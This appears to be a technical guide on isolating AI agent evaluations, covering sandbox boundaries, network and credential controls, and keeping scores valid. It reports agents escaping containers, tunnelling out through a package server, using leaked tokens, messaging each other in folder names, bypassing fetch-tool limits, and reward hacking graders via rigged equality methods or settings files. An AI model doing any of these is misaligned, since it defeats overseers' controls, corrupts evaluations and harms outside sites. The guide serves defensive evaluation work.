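A container combines several of these kernel features. Namespaces give its processes their own view of files, other processes and the network. Control groups limit memory and processor time, and a seccomp profile blocks some system calls. When generated code in a container tries to open `/home/ana/notes.txt`, the host's kernel still handles the request, but it searches the container's files and finds nothing.

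*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container system Kubernetes, points out that one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape from a container. The blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* explains that containers on a machine share the kernel's network code, file caches and memory management, so a flaw in how the kernel reads a malformed network packet affects all of them. The runtime, the program that starts containers, is another possible point of failure.

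An attacker may not need a kernel flaw if the evaluator has chosen a dangerous setting. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that such settings easily end up in improvised harnesses and fast-moving prototypes. One example is privileged mode, which removes most of a container's restrictions and gives it access to the host's devices, including its disks.

An exposed Docker socket is about as dangerous. Programs control Docker through this socket, and an evaluator might share it so that an agent can start its own containers. Docker normally runs as root on the host, so code with access to the socket has nearly as much power over the host as an administrator.

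A writable host mount lets the code change real files on the host, even when the code runs in a microVM. Docker warns that an agent with direct access to a project folder can change build files, editor settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. If the researcher later builds the project on the host, the altered files run with the researcher's permissions. Docker's clone mode avoids this by giving the sandbox a read-only view of the project.

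An unpatched runtime or kernel leaves publicly known flaws open. Inspect requires Docker Engine 24.0.6 or later, but the version check only confirms that Docker has the features Inspect needs. UK AISI makes users responsible for security updates to Docker, the runtime and the host's operating system, even when Docker runs on a remote machine.

A harness can block some of these settings for everyone. On Hawk's clusters, Kubernetes normally rejects privileged containers and host mounts, according to METR.

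*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models can break out of vulnerable containers, and that Claude Mythos Preview saturates the paper's public benchmark of such escapes.

### Why a non-root user isn't enough

Many guides advise running the code in a container as an ordinary user instead of root. This prevents some accidents, such as a command overwriting the container's system files. UK AISI warns against relying on it to contain an adversarial model, because a capable model may be able to become root inside its container.

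The restriction is weak because it relies on the host's kernel to keep track of which user a process belongs to. A kernel flaw that lets a process change its own user removes the restriction and may also give the process access to the host. A fault in a program that legitimately runs with higher privileges in the container can also let other processes gain those privileges.

Hawk's strict level therefore leaves root only six powers, such as changing a file's owner and stopping other users' processes. It doesn't require a non-root user, because most tasks' container images aren't built for one. Hawk's users can add that requirement, but METR notes that the agent can then read Inspect's tools, which Inspect normally installs as root to prevent this.

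### gVisor

gVisor places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between a container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself, as Kubernetes' *gVisor Isolation* describes. The request for the researcher's notes goes to gVisor, which searches the container's files and reports that the path doesn't exist. If the code asks for a file that does exist, gVisor uses a limited set of its own system calls to get the data from the host.

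gVisor has its own implementation of Linux system calls, which probably doesn't have the same flaws as the host's kernel. An attacker would need a flaw in gVisor, and even that might not be enough, because the host applies a seccomp filter to gVisor.

METR reports that some controls locked in an ordinary container appear open under gVisor because gVisor imitates them. Changing these imitations doesn't affect the host, but they can make gVisor look weaker than a container on a quick inspection. Someone testing the boundary should therefore check whether code reached the host, not which controls are visible.

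### MicroVMs

A microVM has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor's virtualization features separate the microVM from the host. When generated code tries to open `/home/ana/notes.txt`, the guest kernel searches the microVM's virtual disk and doesn't find the file. When a file is on the virtual disk, the guest kernel requests its blocks of data, and a program on the host reads them from a disk image. In either case, the host's kernel never receives the file name.

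A flaw in the guest kernel can give an attacker control of the microVM but not of the host. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or in one of the devices it emulates. Firecracker, an open-source program for running microVMs, reduces this risk by emulating very few devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a sandbox for agents, uses it partly for that reason.

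Kata Containers runs each pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together) in a lightweight virtual machine, so each pod gets its own kernel and evaluators can keep their container images. Hawk can also use microVMs on Nitro, Amazon's hypervisor. On a laptop, evaluators can use Docker Sandboxes, which give each coding agent its own microVM, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. A University of Cambridge group is trying them out, although the university's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes its advice as provisional.

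A virtual machine can also hold many containers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a platform DeepSeek built to meet demand for millions of sandboxes at once. Its containers run inside shared virtual machines, each with its own access rules. This protects the physical machine with little overhead per sandbox, but an agent that escaped its container could reach the other samples in the same virtual machine.

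### A separate machine or a hosted service

When the code runs on another computer, the request for the notes never reaches the researcher's laptop. The remote kernel searches its own disk and sends back an error message. The code can still threaten anything on the remote machine, any other system that machine can contact, and the harness that reads its replies. UK AISI has said it is considering the possibility that sandboxed agents could attack Inspect's own Python code through these replies.

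Inspect has extensions for virtual machines managed with Proxmox or Vagrant, and for the cloud services Daytona and Modal. Another service, E2B, builds its sandboxes on Firecracker. A hosted service handles patching, but the evaluator has to trust it to keep customers separated and has to protect the account key.

An evaluator could instead move the whole harness to a disposable machine and run commands there with Inspect's `local` setting. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* recommends `local` only when the evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. Moving the harness protects the evaluator's laptop, but the generated code shares a machine with the harness's credentials and results. Running the code and the harness on separate machines protects those too.

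A stricter option is to run evaluations on dedicated hardware. Straiker, a security company, does this with Apple computers for tests that need macOS. Each computer runs one evaluation at a time, starts every attempt in a fresh virtual machine and holds no long-lived credentials, so even an attacker who took complete control of it would have little to steal or damage.

### Start-up, memory and speed

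Stronger isolation doesn't always take longer to start. The table uses the approximate start times from Wang and Zheng's comparison of isolation tools. The last column multiplies them by 32,800, the number of programs in a full HumanEval run, assuming each program gets a new sandbox and the sandboxes start one at a time.

| Boundary | Start time | 32,800 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | 3 minutes |
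| Bubblewrap or the similar Firejail | 30 ms | 16 minutes |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 55 minutes |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| Docker without root | 300 ms | 2 hours 44 minutes |

Starting 16 sandboxes at once would cut the Docker time to about ten minutes if the machine could handle them without slowing down. These times are rough, since they depend on the machine and Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock. Other sources report somewhat longer times for Firecracker, with 125 milliseconds in Engineer's Codex's *What every dev should know about AI sandboxes* and the low hundreds of milliseconds in *Tracekit Box*.

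The contents of a sandbox can affect its startup time more than the type of boundary does. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) reports that a large web environment took 12.3 seconds to launch in a fresh Docker container and used 6.6 GiB of storage. With copy-on-write storage, in which sandboxes share files until one of them makes a change, it launched in 1.7 seconds and used 12.5 MiB. *Readie* (2026) also attributes long start times to loading software packages and data. Its system creates each new container by copying a saved one that already has most of the packages and data in memory.

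Containers also use little memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured about 50 MB for an idle container and 200 MB at its peak. At that peak, 512 containers need about 100 GB, or 5% of the memory in the paper's 2 TB machine.

Firecracker adds only about 5 MB of memory per microVM, according to Engineer's Codex, but the guest also needs its own memory. Each of Hawk's Nitro sandboxes has a fixed amount, 2 GiB unless the task specifies otherwise. At that size, 512 sandboxes would need 1 TiB.

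Much of this memory is idle for long periods. *TideSand* (2026) shows that agents use the processor in short bursts but keep their memory occupied in between. *TenonAgent* (2026) reclaims memory from Firecracker microVMs while their agents wait for the model to reply, so more commands can run at once. An evaluator without such a system should set the number of parallel samples by available memory, not by average processor load.

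Once a sandbox is running, how much it slows the code depends on what the code does. In *Nexus* (2026), a Docker container added 0.03 to 1.2 milliseconds to each request, compared with running the same software directly on the same kernel. Wang and Zheng found a larger loss with Redis, a fast database, which reached only about 76% of its normal throughput in Docker. Sandlock caused no measurable loss in that test.

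gVisor has more to do, since it handles every system call itself. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of running agents in healthcare, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20% to 40% more overhead when reading files in sequence. The network delay hardly mattered, because the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. An evaluation that compiles large projects or reads large datasets would notice the slower file access more. Kata was also slow in a web-server test in *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), with the lowest throughput at almost every file size.

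METR's figures for Kata show how much a particular configuration can add. On Hawk's `lockdown` network, every new program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. A loop that started one program after another managed about 35 starts a second, compared with about 410 on the `open` network, where programs don't wait. For a build that starts 10,000 programs in sequence, this gives

10,000 ÷ 35 ≈ 286 seconds on `lockdown`

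10,000 ÷ 410 ≈ 24 seconds on `open`.

Both figures come from Kata microVMs, so having a separate kernel doesn't explain the difference. The difference also shrinks when the work runs in parallel. Eight loops together reached about 190 starts a second on `lockdown` and 360 on `open`. At those rates, the same build would take 53 and 28 seconds. With 64 loops, there was no difference. METR measured the single loop on `lockdown` using half a processor, so a larger sandbox may behave differently. An evaluator whose task has a tight time limit should try the slowest build on `lockdown` before choosing it.

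### Software that won't run

Some tasks fail under stronger isolation because they need a feature that the boundary doesn't provide. gVisor implements only part of Linux's system calls, so some programs break. Firecracker needs access to the processor's virtualization features, which many rented virtual machines don't offer.

Hawk's documentation lists more specific gaps. Its Kata sandboxes run only on x86-64 processors and can't run 32-bit programs. Its Nitro sandboxes can't run 32-bit programs either, unless the operator or user selects a special version. Chromium's built-in sandbox and bubblewrap fail on Nitro because it lacks a Linux feature they need. METR recommends gVisor for tasks that depend on either tool.

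Other limits can end a sample partway through. A Nitro sandbox has a fixed-size disk, 10 GiB by default, and a task that fills it gets an error. Hawk terminates a Kata microVM that moves more than about 8 GiB of data in and out over its lifetime or exceeds its memory limit. The host's cache for the microVM's disk counts toward that memory limit, so heavy disk writes can end a sample even when the programs inside use little memory.

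Tasks that use graphics processors (GPUs) are harder to isolate. When a Hawk user permits a GPU under strict, the part of the task that needs it runs in an ordinary container on the host's kernel, and root's six remaining powers apply to that kernel. METR suggests compensating either by removing internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approvals, or by using dedicated machines. Dedicated machines are the best of these options for hostile code because they also limit the damage if the container fails.

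### OpenAI's change after July 2026

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, and at least some of these containers ran inside virtual machines. An agent took control of one of these virtual machines and tried to reach the internet from it. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the package server instead.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It surrounds these sandboxes with two independent sets of network controls, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services they can still contact. The design accounts for the possibility that any one sandbox, service or machine could fail, including through an undiscovered flaw.

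The new requirement would have limited the container escape of July 19. With a separate kernel for each sandbox, the same Linux flaw would have given the agents access only to the virtual machine. The requirement wouldn't have closed the route through the package server, which was outside the sandbox. An evaluator who adopts virtual machines but lets agents reach a flawed shared service would still have that weakness.

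### Matching the boundary to the evaluation

Anthropic divides the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. An escape is more likely when the model is more capable or the task rewards breaking into systems. The possible damage depends on what the host holds and can reach. UK AISI's guide for evaluators follows a similar principle, which *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* summarizes as matching containment to the risk of the work. AISI's toolkit offers Docker for getting started, Kubernetes for complex environments, and Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

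Removing credentials and private files from the host should come first, because it reduces the damage whichever boundary fails. The next most important choice is between a container, which shares the host's kernel, and a sandbox with its own kernel. An ordinary container is reasonable for short functions, which get one attempt and a few seconds to run. A frontier agent with a shell can explore its surroundings for hours and retry after each failure. After the container escapes of 2026, sharing a kernel with such an agent is hard to justify if the host holds anything of value.

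The table gives the suggested minimum isolation for common cases. A stronger boundary is always acceptable if the task runs in it. Each case assumes current security updates and none of the dangerous container settings.

| Model and task | What the host holds | Minimum boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Small model writing short functions | Nothing of value, on a machine that the evaluator deletes afterwards | A separate process with time and memory limits |
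| Small model writing short functions | The researcher's personal files | Landlock and seccomp rules, or a container |
| Frontier model writing short functions | Work files, but no credentials or other people's data | A container without network access |
| Frontier agent with a shell, doing ordinary tasks | Other samples or other people's data | gVisor or a microVM for each sample |
| Frontier agent doing cybersecurity tasks, or running with reduced safeguards | Only the evaluation | A microVM for each sample, on dedicated machines |
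| Frontier agent that needs a GPU | Only this sample | A restricted container on a dedicated machine, which the evaluator wipes afterwards |

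## Closing the network and keeping credentials out

A microVM protects the machine it runs on, but it doesn't protect other people's websites if the code inside can connect to them. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity evaluations described in its July disclosure on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, but this didn't protect the outside companies that Claude broke into.

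Network access is therefore a separate decision from whether to use a container or virtual machine. `incr_list` needs nothing from outside, so its sandbox should have no network access. But an evaluator can later enable access by accident when changing something unrelated.

### How Inspect's offline default can disappear

Inspect describes its Docker containers in a Compose file. If the evaluator doesn't supply one, Inspect generates it, and the lines that matter here amount to:

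```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: python:3.12-bookworm
    network_mode: none
```

The last line cuts off every process in the container from all networks. Suppose some HumanEval programs then run out of memory, and the evaluator writes a `compose.yaml` to set a higher limit:

```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: python:3.12-bookworm
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    mem_limit: 2gb
```

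The `command` line only keeps the container running. UK AISI warns that a custom Compose file replaces the generated one instead of adding to it, which removes `network_mode: none`. Docker Compose then applies its default, a network with outbound internet access. An evaluator who writes a custom file just to add memory therefore also lets the model's code reach the internet. Configuring the container in Python through Inspect's `ComposeConfig` has the same effect. Repeating `network_mode: none` in the custom configuration fixes both cases.

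The mistake won't show up in the scores, because a correct `incr_list` passes its tests with or without a network. A missing restriction doesn't cause a task to fail, as a missing package can, so people are less likely to notice it.

If a configuration file describes several containers, each needs its own `network_mode` line. A sample can also have its own configuration file, which takes precedence over the task's when both use Docker, so each sample's file needs the line too.

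The same file can also have different effects on different systems. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes the network rules in Hawk, where a sandbox starts with access only to the cluster's name server and to other containers in the same sample. The table compares how Docker and Hawk's standard level treat a file that describes one container.

| Network setting in the file | Docker | Hawk on Kubernetes, standard level |
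|---|---|---|
| None written | Outbound internet | No internet |
| `network_mode: none` | No network | No network |
| `network_mode: bridge` | Outbound internet | Outbound internet |

A task with no network setting is offline on Hawk but has network access when run with Docker on a laptop. Evaluators should therefore state the setting explicitly, even when it matches the default. Enforcing the limit somewhere the task's files can't change it is safer still. Hawk's strict level does this by letting only the evaluation's own configuration open the network.

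### How much of the network to open

With no network, the code can use only what is already in its sandbox. The harness can still run commands and copy files, because it reaches the container through Docker or Kubernetes rather than through the container's network. Evaluators can install packages while building the container's image, since `network_mode: none` applies only when the container runs.

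An evaluator who takes a task offline can accidentally make it impossible, as OpenAI did with the spreadsheet task in May, and the agent may then look for another way out of the sandbox. Before closing the network, an evaluator should search the tasks for links and copy the linked files into the sandbox. Inspect has a `files` field on each sample for this.

Some tasks need several machines that communicate, such as an agent's computer and a fictional company's server. Marking their shared network `internal: true` lets them reach each other and nothing else. If the agent then mistakes a real company for the fictional one, it can't connect to the real company's servers.

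This arrangement fails when one of the machines has another connection. Hawk grants internet access to a whole sandbox, so giving it to one container would give it to all the others except those set to `network_mode: none`. It therefore rejects a file that gives one container internet access while another is only on an internal network. Two offline containers can still exchange files if they share a storage volume, as they do in one of UK AISI's examples.

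Other tasks need a few outside sites, often to install software. An egress proxy can restrict a sandbox to those sites. It is a program outside the sandbox that receives each outgoing request, compares the destination with an allowlist, and forwards or refuses the request. On Hawk, an evaluator who wants to permit only Python's package index can write:

```yaml
isolation:
  allow_domains: [pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org]
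```

When `pip` requests a package, Hawk's proxy checks that the host's exact name is on its allowlist and doesn't resolve to a private IP address. By default, the proxy accepts only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally read data rather than send it, and limits their content to one byte. An exception allows `git clone` from three large code-hosting sites, but `git push` still fails there.

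Data can still get out through such a proxy. METR points out that an agent can put data in the address it requests, and that some sites may act on a plain GET request. Hawk's Kata microVMs can use a different proxy, which doesn't stop an agent from uploading data to a permitted package index. If the operator has turned off Hawk's own proxy, an agent can send any type of request to the permitted hosts, even though the evaluator's configuration looks the same.

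An allowlist can also block legitimate work. Permitting `hf.co` isn't enough for a download from Hugging Face, because the files come from two other hosts. Java programs and `ssh` ignore the usual proxy settings, so they can't reach even the allowed hosts through Hawk's proxy. An agent that chooses one of these tools may score lower than one that uses `curl`.

A cached copy of the web lets an agent read many pages without a live connection. A service outside the sandbox stores the pages in advance and returns them on request. The agent can't submit a form or break into a server, because no live site receives its requests. However, the stored pages go out of date, and the agent can't read any page that the service didn't store.

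Some caches avoid that problem by fetching missing pages from the live web, but this gives the sandbox an internet connection again. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave some sandboxes internet content through a service called WebCache, with central controls on what they could do. According to OpenAI, agents in May used WebCache and access tokens they had found online to create a repository on Hugging Face, then set up a small program on the site that relayed their requests elsewhere. A cache can prevent this by answering only from stored pages and refusing every request that would change something.

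Full internet access lets an agent download any tool, read any page and attack any site. The agent can also find credentials that the evaluator never gave it, such as the 14 working Hugging Face user tokens that an OpenAI agent found in a public dataset. On Hawk, opening the whole internet usually removes the egress proxy, so requests are no longer recorded. Hawk still blocks access to the cluster's own machines and to other samples. All its sandboxes share one public address, so a website that blocks a misbehaving agent may block every other agent in the evaluation.

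### Indirect routes

A sandbox with no direct internet connection may still be able to reach a service that has one. A common example is a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of public software. If the mirror fetches packages on request, an agent that controls what it fetches can use the mirror's internet connection, as agents did with OpenAI's package server.

A mirror can also connect samples meant to be separate. OpenAI reports that agents were leaving each other messages in folder names on the server days after it removed the shared credential.

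Sandboxes can install software without writing to the package mirror, so the mirror should be read-only for every sandbox. It should also hold a fixed set of packages and have no internet connection. If the evaluator knows in advance which packages the task needs, putting them in the image and leaving out the mirror is simpler.

Tools that run in the harness are another indirect route. UK AISI notes that `network_mode: none` doesn't restrict Inspect's `web_search()` tool or the code of custom tools and graders, because they run outside the container. An agent in a container without network access can therefore still search the internet if the evaluator has given it `web_search()`.

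Restrictions inside such a tool can be hard to get right. Anthropic limits the length of web addresses in some of its fetch tools to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks, according to Search Engine Journal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists using URL shorteners to get around these limits as one of four categories of unintended behaviour. A shortener replaces a long address with a short one that leads to the same page, so the address passes the tool's length check. Anthropic has since restricted its fetch tool much more heavily.

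Even if a Hawk user permits only `pypi.org`, a search tool that runs on the model provider's servers can still access the rest of the internet. Hawk's operators can turn on a check that, at its strict level, rejects requests for such tools before they reach the provider. It also rejects requests that ask the provider to load an image or file from a web address, since that too is internet access.

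METR documents gaps in this check. It works only when the evaluation uses Hawk's restricted credentials and is marked as strict as a whole, not just for a single task, because all tasks in the evaluation share one access token. The error message doesn't name the setting that would lift the restriction, because the model under evaluation may read the message. On other systems, the evaluator has to turn off each of these tools in the requests to the provider.

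### Keeping keys out of the sandbox

Evaluating a model through a paid service requires a key, but the sandbox usually doesn't need it. In Hawk, the runner outside the sandbox sends the task to the model, receives a command and passes only the command into the sandbox. The runner sends a short-lived token to an internal gateway, which calls the provider, so the runner doesn't hold the provider's key either. Hawk rejects any evaluation whose configuration contains an `api_key` setting.

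Some agent programs run inside the sandbox and call the model from there. A proxy can keep the API key out of their reach. The agent sends its request without a key, the proxy checks the destination and adds the key, and the provider's response returns through the proxy. Hawk's egress proxy can do this for outside services, for example by adding a token for private models on Hugging Face.

The agent never sees the token, but it can still make any request that the proxy will add the token to. A narrow rule that names both the host and the permitted paths limits the harm. METR gives another reason to name the paths. Some pages repeat a request's headers in their reply, so a proxy that added a token to a request for such a page would reveal the token to the agent.

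A sandbox on a cloud machine can obtain credentials that nobody deliberately put there. On Amazon's cloud, programs can request temporary credentials from fixed internal addresses. Hawk blocks these addresses for every sandbox on its clusters, even when a task has full internet access. Evaluators who run Docker on a rented machine have to set up this protection themselves.

When a task does need a credential, that credential should grant as little access as possible. For example, METR recommends using a token that can only read repositories to copy a private project from GitLab. Hawk applies the same principle to the runner's access to stored results. METR's *Security* describes a token broker, a service that checks the user's permissions and issues storage credentials for a single evaluation.

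The broker can also require a second token that proves which evaluation the request comes from. Without this requirement, a runner with broad permissions could request another evaluation's credentials and reach its files. By default, Hawk logs a missing or mismatched token but may still issue the credentials if the user's permissions allow it. The operator can enforce the requirement by setting `requireJobToken`.

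Giving credentials a short lifetime limits the damage if they are stolen. Tokens for Hawk's account-provisioning service last five minutes, and each works with only one service. OpenAI reports that during the July incident, its package server issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. The attacker who stole METR's model key in March used it for three weeks.

METR tells operators to make users' access tokens last at least 30 minutes, because with shorter lifetimes a runner's calls to the model can fail on every retry. A long evaluation therefore needs to renew its tokens automatically, and the renewal should happen outside the sandbox.

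If a sample needs a credential, it should have its own. Staff can then tell from the service's log which sample made a request, and can revoke that sample's credential without stopping the others. OpenAI's shared package credential couldn't by itself identify the agent behind a request.

### The companies' rules of 2026

On August 31, Anthropic published rules for organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, these organizations must run cybersecurity evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model's own service, with the keys kept outside the sandbox, and the organizations must verify this set-up before every evaluation. Anthropic follows the same rules internally, but they don't apply to customers who use its models with safeguards on.

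If a partner's evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. Under the rules, the prompt should also tell the model not to access the internet, instead of claiming that there is no access. That claim was false in the July cases. An instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, and it doesn't give the model a reason to think that a real website is simulated.

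In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after a review found that models had misused ordinary websites. An earlier suspension had covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. Search Engine Journal reports that the wider suspension will last until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. In tests, Anthropic's new measures blocked all the reported cases, but it already knew about those cases. According to Engadget, Anthropic stopped running some public evaluations and moved others to offline versions or rebuilt them to avoid live websites.

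OpenAI now runs high-risk or untrusted code behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. If an agent takes over the virtual machine around its sandbox, as two agents did on July 9, the cluster's controls should still limit its network access. This works only if no single mistake or stolen credential can open both layers, so OpenAI is also adding controls that stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits.

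Two layers don't help if a permitted service offers another way out, as the package server did. OpenAI now prohibits direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work. Such work may use only a cached service, and only when a specific task requires it. Other research needs case-by-case approval to fetch live pages.

### Testing models that will work online

The main objection to these rules is that people use the same models online. A model that books travel or fills in forms must handle pages that change, fail to load or contain hostile instructions, and an offline test may include none of these. UK AISI gave its agents internet access for a similar reason, to match the conditions of a human attacker. Testing offline also makes scores harder to compare, because the public web-search benchmarks that developers use run on the live internet by default. And Anthropic learned about the behaviour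 it reported in October because its models were online.

One alternative is a working copy of the website, called a replica, that the evaluator controls. An agent can submit its forms or break its database without affecting anyone else. Replicas take time to build and usually leave out parts of the original. They also need a closed network, because an agent that loses access to the replica may turn to the real site, as one of Anthropic's models did with a government form. The replica's address should end in `.test`, which internet standards reserve for testing, so that it can't match a real organization's site.

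Recorded pages are cheaper and suit tasks that are mainly searching and reading. Every model gets the same pages, so a difference in scores can't come from a website changing between runs. But a recording can't respond to an action nobody anticipated, so it is a poor way to test an agent that has to complete a purchase.

A language model can also simulate the outside world by inventing the result of each tool call. Anthropic used this method on a model it had deliberately trained on 80 environments vulnerable to cheating. In simulation, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. Anthropic found that several of its publicly available models behaved much less badly in the same simulations. The method can reveal dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, since the simulation may lack the confusing page or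 server flaw that would make a model misbehave on the real web.

Some live testing is still necessary because none of these substitutes shows how closely offline results match live ones. This justifies allowing live access as an exception, not as the default. An evaluator could run 1,000 tasks offline and repeat 50 of them online under close supervision. At the illustrative rate of one incident in 50,000 live runs, the chance of an incident would be about 0.1%, compared with 2% if all 1,000 ran online. However, 50 live runs would reveal only a large difference from the offline score, because with a pass rate near 50% their margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

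Not all the live runs need full access either. A proxy that permits only reading would probably have blocked the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because web forms normally send their contents in a type of request it refuses. It might not have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from querying a paid database with a token meant for the site's visitors, since such a query can look like ordinary reading. For tasks that require an agent to send something, the evaluator can ask the site's owner for permission and limit the allowlist to that site.

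## Keeping the scores valid

A sandbox that protects the host and the outside world can still produce a wrong score. Tested code can raise its own grade if it shares files or a process with the grader, and correct work can fail if the sandbox runs out of memory or stops responding. Because the first error raises the score and the second lowers it, the total can look plausible even when the grading is wrong.

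### How tested code can change its grade

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. HumanEval allows this because the model's function and its tests run as one program. If `incr_list` returned an object whose equality method always returns `True`, all three assertions would hold and the harness would record a pass. A container or microVM wouldn't prevent this, because the exploit happens inside the process that runs the tests.

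SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness. Before testing the agent's patch, its grader restores the test files on its list but leaves any files the agent added. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* shows that a patch could include a nine-line settings file that the test program loads automatically and that turns every result into a pass.

That audit covered ten well-known agent benchmarks. An auditing agent found 219 flaws in them, then built exploits using only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. On nine of the benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, the exploits got near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The most common causes were graders that shared the tested agent's environment and graders that relied on output the tested agent could alter.

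Patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but a second search found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks, which already had better isolation and stricter handling of the agent's output. Three rounds of patching reduced the share to below 10% in all four, and to zero in two of them. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first round because their design puts the grader in the same environment as the agent, and a patch can't separate them.

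### How often models cheat

Unlike the audit, which measured what is possible, other studies have measured what models do. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which may explain part of the gap, though the tasks may also have been harder.

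*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the task description, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way. The 76% doesn't measure cheating on ordinary benchmarks, where most tasks can be solved honestly. Still, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken.

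Cheating rates are lower when honest solutions exist. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, none newer than Claude Opus 4.5, on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts. Rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and every model cheated more on harder versions of the tasks.

Newer models cheat too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, and it found no clear link between cheating and capability. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

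### Separating the grader from the tested code

Thaman also compared an ordinary set-up with a hardened one, which had protected grading files, strict output formats, checks on each step and less access to files. Hardening reduced cheating across all models from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the protections didn't hinder honest work.

The first protection is to keep answers out of the sandbox. In one of Thaman's runs, o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the task description hadn't mentioned and copied them. With the file's folder removed, the same agent solved the task honestly.

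This problem is harder for benchmarks built from old software bugs, because the fixes are already public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a coding-tool company, of 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of its successful runs, the model had looked up the fix instead of working it out, usually on the web and sometimes in the project's version history. Cursor then deleted the history before each run, restored it only for scoring, and limited the network to package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

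The 63% overstates how much the lookups raised the score. It corresponds to about 55 of the 87.1 points, but closing those routes lowered the score by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of the bugs without looking up the fix. Some of that drop may have come from losing legitimate uses of the web.

Another option is to hide the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that this reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that drop, but models could still write code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer.

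Once the agent stops, the harness should start a fresh environment for grading. This leaves behind any background processes the agent started and any programs it replaced. Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, has a setting for this:

```toml
artifacts = ["/tmp/answer.json"]

[verifier]
environment_mode = "separate"
```

Harbor copies only the files listed under `artifacts` into the grader's sandbox, so the grader can't inspect a web server that the agent left running. The task can instead require the agent to save the server's files and a start-up script, which the grader uses to restart the server.

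A fresh container wouldn't stop the SWE-bench exploit, because the harmful settings file is part of the patch and would be copied in with it. The harness should accept changes only to the files a solution might need, and then restore the tests and their settings from a clean copy. The task description should state these limits, or an honest agent may lose credit for changing a file it didn't know was off-limits.

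Even reading a file is risky if the grader has more privileges than the agent. An agent could replace its answer file with a link to a file that only root can open, such as the answer key. In Inspect, a grader can call `read_file` with `user="agent"`, which applies the agent's permissions even when the path is a link. UK AISI warns that leaving out `user` gives the call root access if root is the sandbox's default user.

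For a function like `incr_list`, the grader can check the output outside the sandbox. It sends in [3, 2, 1], receives the result as JSON and compares it with [4, 3, 2]. The expected answer never enters the sandbox, and a rigged comparison method can't pass through JSON. This doesn't work for most software repairs, whose tests have to call the project's code directly.

In those cases, the grader needs evidence that the tests finished. If it passes any program that exits without an error, code can pass by exiting before a test has run. ByteDance's SandboxFusion, a service that runs code for graders, appends a random string that must appear in the output, and a program that stops early never prints it. The string is weaker evidence if the tested code can read it. It also doesn't prove that the results are genuine, since the settings file in the SWE-bench example would let the tests finish and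 change only the results they report.

A missing result should never count as a pass. The benchmark audit found that in MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, a crash in the scoring code produced an empty score that later code didn't treat as a failure. In FrontierSWE, a software benchmark, the agent could write a winning score file in advance, and the harness would read it if the grader crashed. Recording the score outside the agent's sandbox prevents this.

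### Graders that are models with a shell

The text a model grader reads can influence what it does. WebArena inserts the agent's answer into the grader's prompt without marking where the answer begins or ends, so an answer worded like grading guidance could change the verdict. The audit rated this kind of flaw as milder than most, but it is more serious when the grader has a shell. Such a grader also reads the agent's files, code comments and logs, and hostile text in any of them could affect which commands it runs.

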